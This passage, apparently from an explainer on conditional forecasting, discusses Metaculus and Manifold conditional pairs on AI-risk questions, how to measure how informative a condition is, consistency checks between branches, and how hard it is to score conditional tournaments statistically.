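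In 2025, the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Another post, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests that readers could borrow someone else's tree and put in their own probabilities. Correcting a flawed model is usually easier than building one, and two people who filled in the same tree could see whether they disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would mean.

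### Conditional pairs

In Metaculus's conditional pairs, forecasters predict the child question under each answer to the parent, which provides both probabilities that the measure needs. When it introduced the format, Metaculus (2023) gave the example of whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and 44% if it didn't.

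The 12-point gap doesn't show how informative the condition is without the parent's own probability. The expected squared change is largest if the parent has a 50% chance, and even then it is 0.25 × 0.12² = 0.0036, only 1.4% of the uncertainty about Alphabet. A result this small can still be useful because, as FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* points out, discovering that a condition doesn't affect the outcome is a real finding.

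Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a series that pairs FRI's ultimate question with four of its best conditions. Manifold has markets on the same events, and their prices are enough for a worked example. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 34% with five traders. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, which asks FRI's ultimate question under each condition, the price was 34% with administrative disempowerment and 8% without it. The informativeness is therefore

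0.34 × 0.66 × (0.34 − 0.08)² ≈ 0.015.

The implied overall risk is 17%, so learning whether the condition holds would remove about 11% of the uncertainty. This is about three times the average for superforecasters in FRI's study and nine times the average for experts.

That figure is unreliable because only two people had traded in the conditional market and its prices contradict each other. The overall risk has to lie between the two branches of every pair. The market put the risk at 13% if deep learning revenue doubled every two years and 5% if it didn't. It put the risk at 45% if developers shut down an AI because it sought power and 13% if they didn't. The only overall risk that fits both pairs is 13%, which would require revenue to be certain to double and the shutdown to be certain not to happen. Even then, it wouldn't match the 17% from the first pair.

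Anyone can run the same check on a Metaculus pair, because the child question has its own forecast, and that should also lie between the forecasts in the two branches. The check is less reliable when the forecasts come from different sites. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) put FRI's ultimate question to Metaculus users, and 76 of them gave it a 2% chance, which was lower than the forecast in every branch on Manifold.

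A single community forecast can also hide two camps like the ones FRI studied. When only 44 people had answered on Metaculus, the median was 1% and the mean was 19%. How informative a condition is for the median forecaster may then be a poor guide to how informative it is for the worried minority.

### Can anyone check the difference?

When a pair resolves, only one branch gets a score. If the parent happens, forecasters learn something about p1 and nothing about p0, so no single pair can show whether the gap between them was right. Checking that requires many pairs. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), which ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024, was designed to release about 60 conditional questions, one a week, and have forecasters predict both branches of each.

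A tournament of that size can identify people who are good at conditional questions, but it is a weak test of whether a condition is informative. Suppose half of the 60 parents happen, leaving 30 scored forecasts on each side. If most of the outcomes are close to a coin toss, luck would typically shift the average result on each side by about 9 points and the difference between the sides by about 13, which is larger than the gap in the Bing example.

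Rare conditions would be even harder to check. If each parent had a 10% chance of resolving Yes, only about six "if Yes" forecasts would receive a score, and luck could easily move their average by 20 points. Scoring 30 of them would take about 300 pairs, or nearly six years at one pair a week.
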